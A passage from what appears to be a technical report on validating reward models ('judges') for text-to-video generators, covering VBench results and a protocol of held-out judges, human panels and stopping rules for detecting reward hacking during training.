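Much of the gain came from VBench's semantic score, which measures how well a clip matches its prompt. That score accounts for about 1.3 of the 2.0 points Wan2.1 gained and nearly all of the 1.1 points CogVideoX gained. Choosing stiller clips would not easily produce such a gain. The gain in the quality score is harder to interpret, because VBench's consistency scores tend to be higher for still clips.

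The result also depends on an unusual way of choosing clips. For each VBench dimension, Zhang and colleagues ranked the clips by whichever of their three scores was closest to that dimension. The total could therefore count one clip for following the prompt and another for picture quality. A user who needs one clip has to combine the three scores, and this test doesn't show how well that works.

A higher VBench total also doesn't show that viewers would prefer the chosen clips. On a separate set of human preferences, FIRM-Video beat InternVL3-8B on three individual dimensions, but they were almost level on overall preference, at 27.8 and 27.2. The scoring gives half a point for a correctly identified tie, so random guessing would not score 50. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a generator on the judge, and success in choosing among eight ordinary clips can't show how a generator would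 change over thousands of training updates.

### Validating the judge during training

A developer should begin with clips from the generator that the judge will train. Fifty prompts with eight clips each would be enough for a first test. Within each prompt, the developer compares the judge's scores with a panel's and calculates the gain, which is how much higher the panel rates the judge's top-scoring clip than the average clip. The expected gain for judge J is 0.28, and this test would measure it to within about 0.1 with 24 raters per clip. Correlations will usually be lower than on mixed clips because clips from the same prompt differ less.

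Good evidence supports using the generator's own clips. VideoScore fell to chance on newer generators. Mi and colleagues' judge, trained on Wan2.1, correctly judged 74% of clips from two other generators, while the same kind of judge trained on those generators' clips reached 86%. Lian and colleagues' judge of prompt match fell from 79% to 60% on clips from other generators. The recommendation to test within each prompt is an inference from how selection and reinforcement learning work.

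The developer should also keep a second judge out of training, preferably one with a different network and different human data. This judge must not be used to choose training clips or settings, or it becomes part of the target. VBench exposed the failures in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, which is direct evidence that an outside program can detect reward hacking. The developer should look at separate scores, because in those experiments subject consistency alone would have made the loss of movement look like progress.

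A fresh panel should then compare checkpoints, saved copies of the generator from different points in training. Raters see clips that the new checkpoint and the original generator made from the same prompts and seeds, and they choose the better clip or call the two equal. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses this three-way choice because forcing people to choose between nearly equal clips adds noise. With 400 independent comparisons and no ties, the margin of error on a 50% win rate is about five percentage points.

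There is ample precedent for human tests of finished generators, including *T2V-Turbo* and Liu and colleagues' work. The recommendation to test checkpoints during training is an inference from how quickly training can go wrong. In one of Su and colleagues' runs, dynamic degree fell from 71 to 17 in 50 updates. A human panel can't test that often, so the second judge and a simple measure of motion should run frequently and trigger a human test when either score changes sharply.

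Before training begins, the developer needs a rule for stopping if the panel's gain falls as a share of the judge's. A gap between the two gains isn't enough reason to stop, because only 40% of judge J's apparent gain would be expected to appear in the panel's ratings. If the judge's score rises by 0.5 and human ratings rise by 0.2, training is going as expected. If the score then rises by another 0.5 and the ratings don't move, the developer should stop and return to the earlier checkpoint. This calculation requires the panel to grade clips as well as compare them. The rule is an inference from the arithmetic, and its thresholds would need testing. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favors those that scored well by chance, so the final choice needs a test on sealed prompts.

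To continue training after that point, the developer should collect new human ratings of the generator's current clips and retrain the judge on some of them, keeping the rest for validation. VideoScore's failure on newer generators shows why old ratings aren't enough. Su and colleagues' experiments give some support for refitting the judge, but they used existing preferences between real videos, not new ratings of generated ones. They note that researchers have retrained reward models for language models on fresh preferences, but argue that this is too slow for latent rewards, which can fail within a few hundred updates. A developer would therefore have to pause training while the panel rates the new clips.
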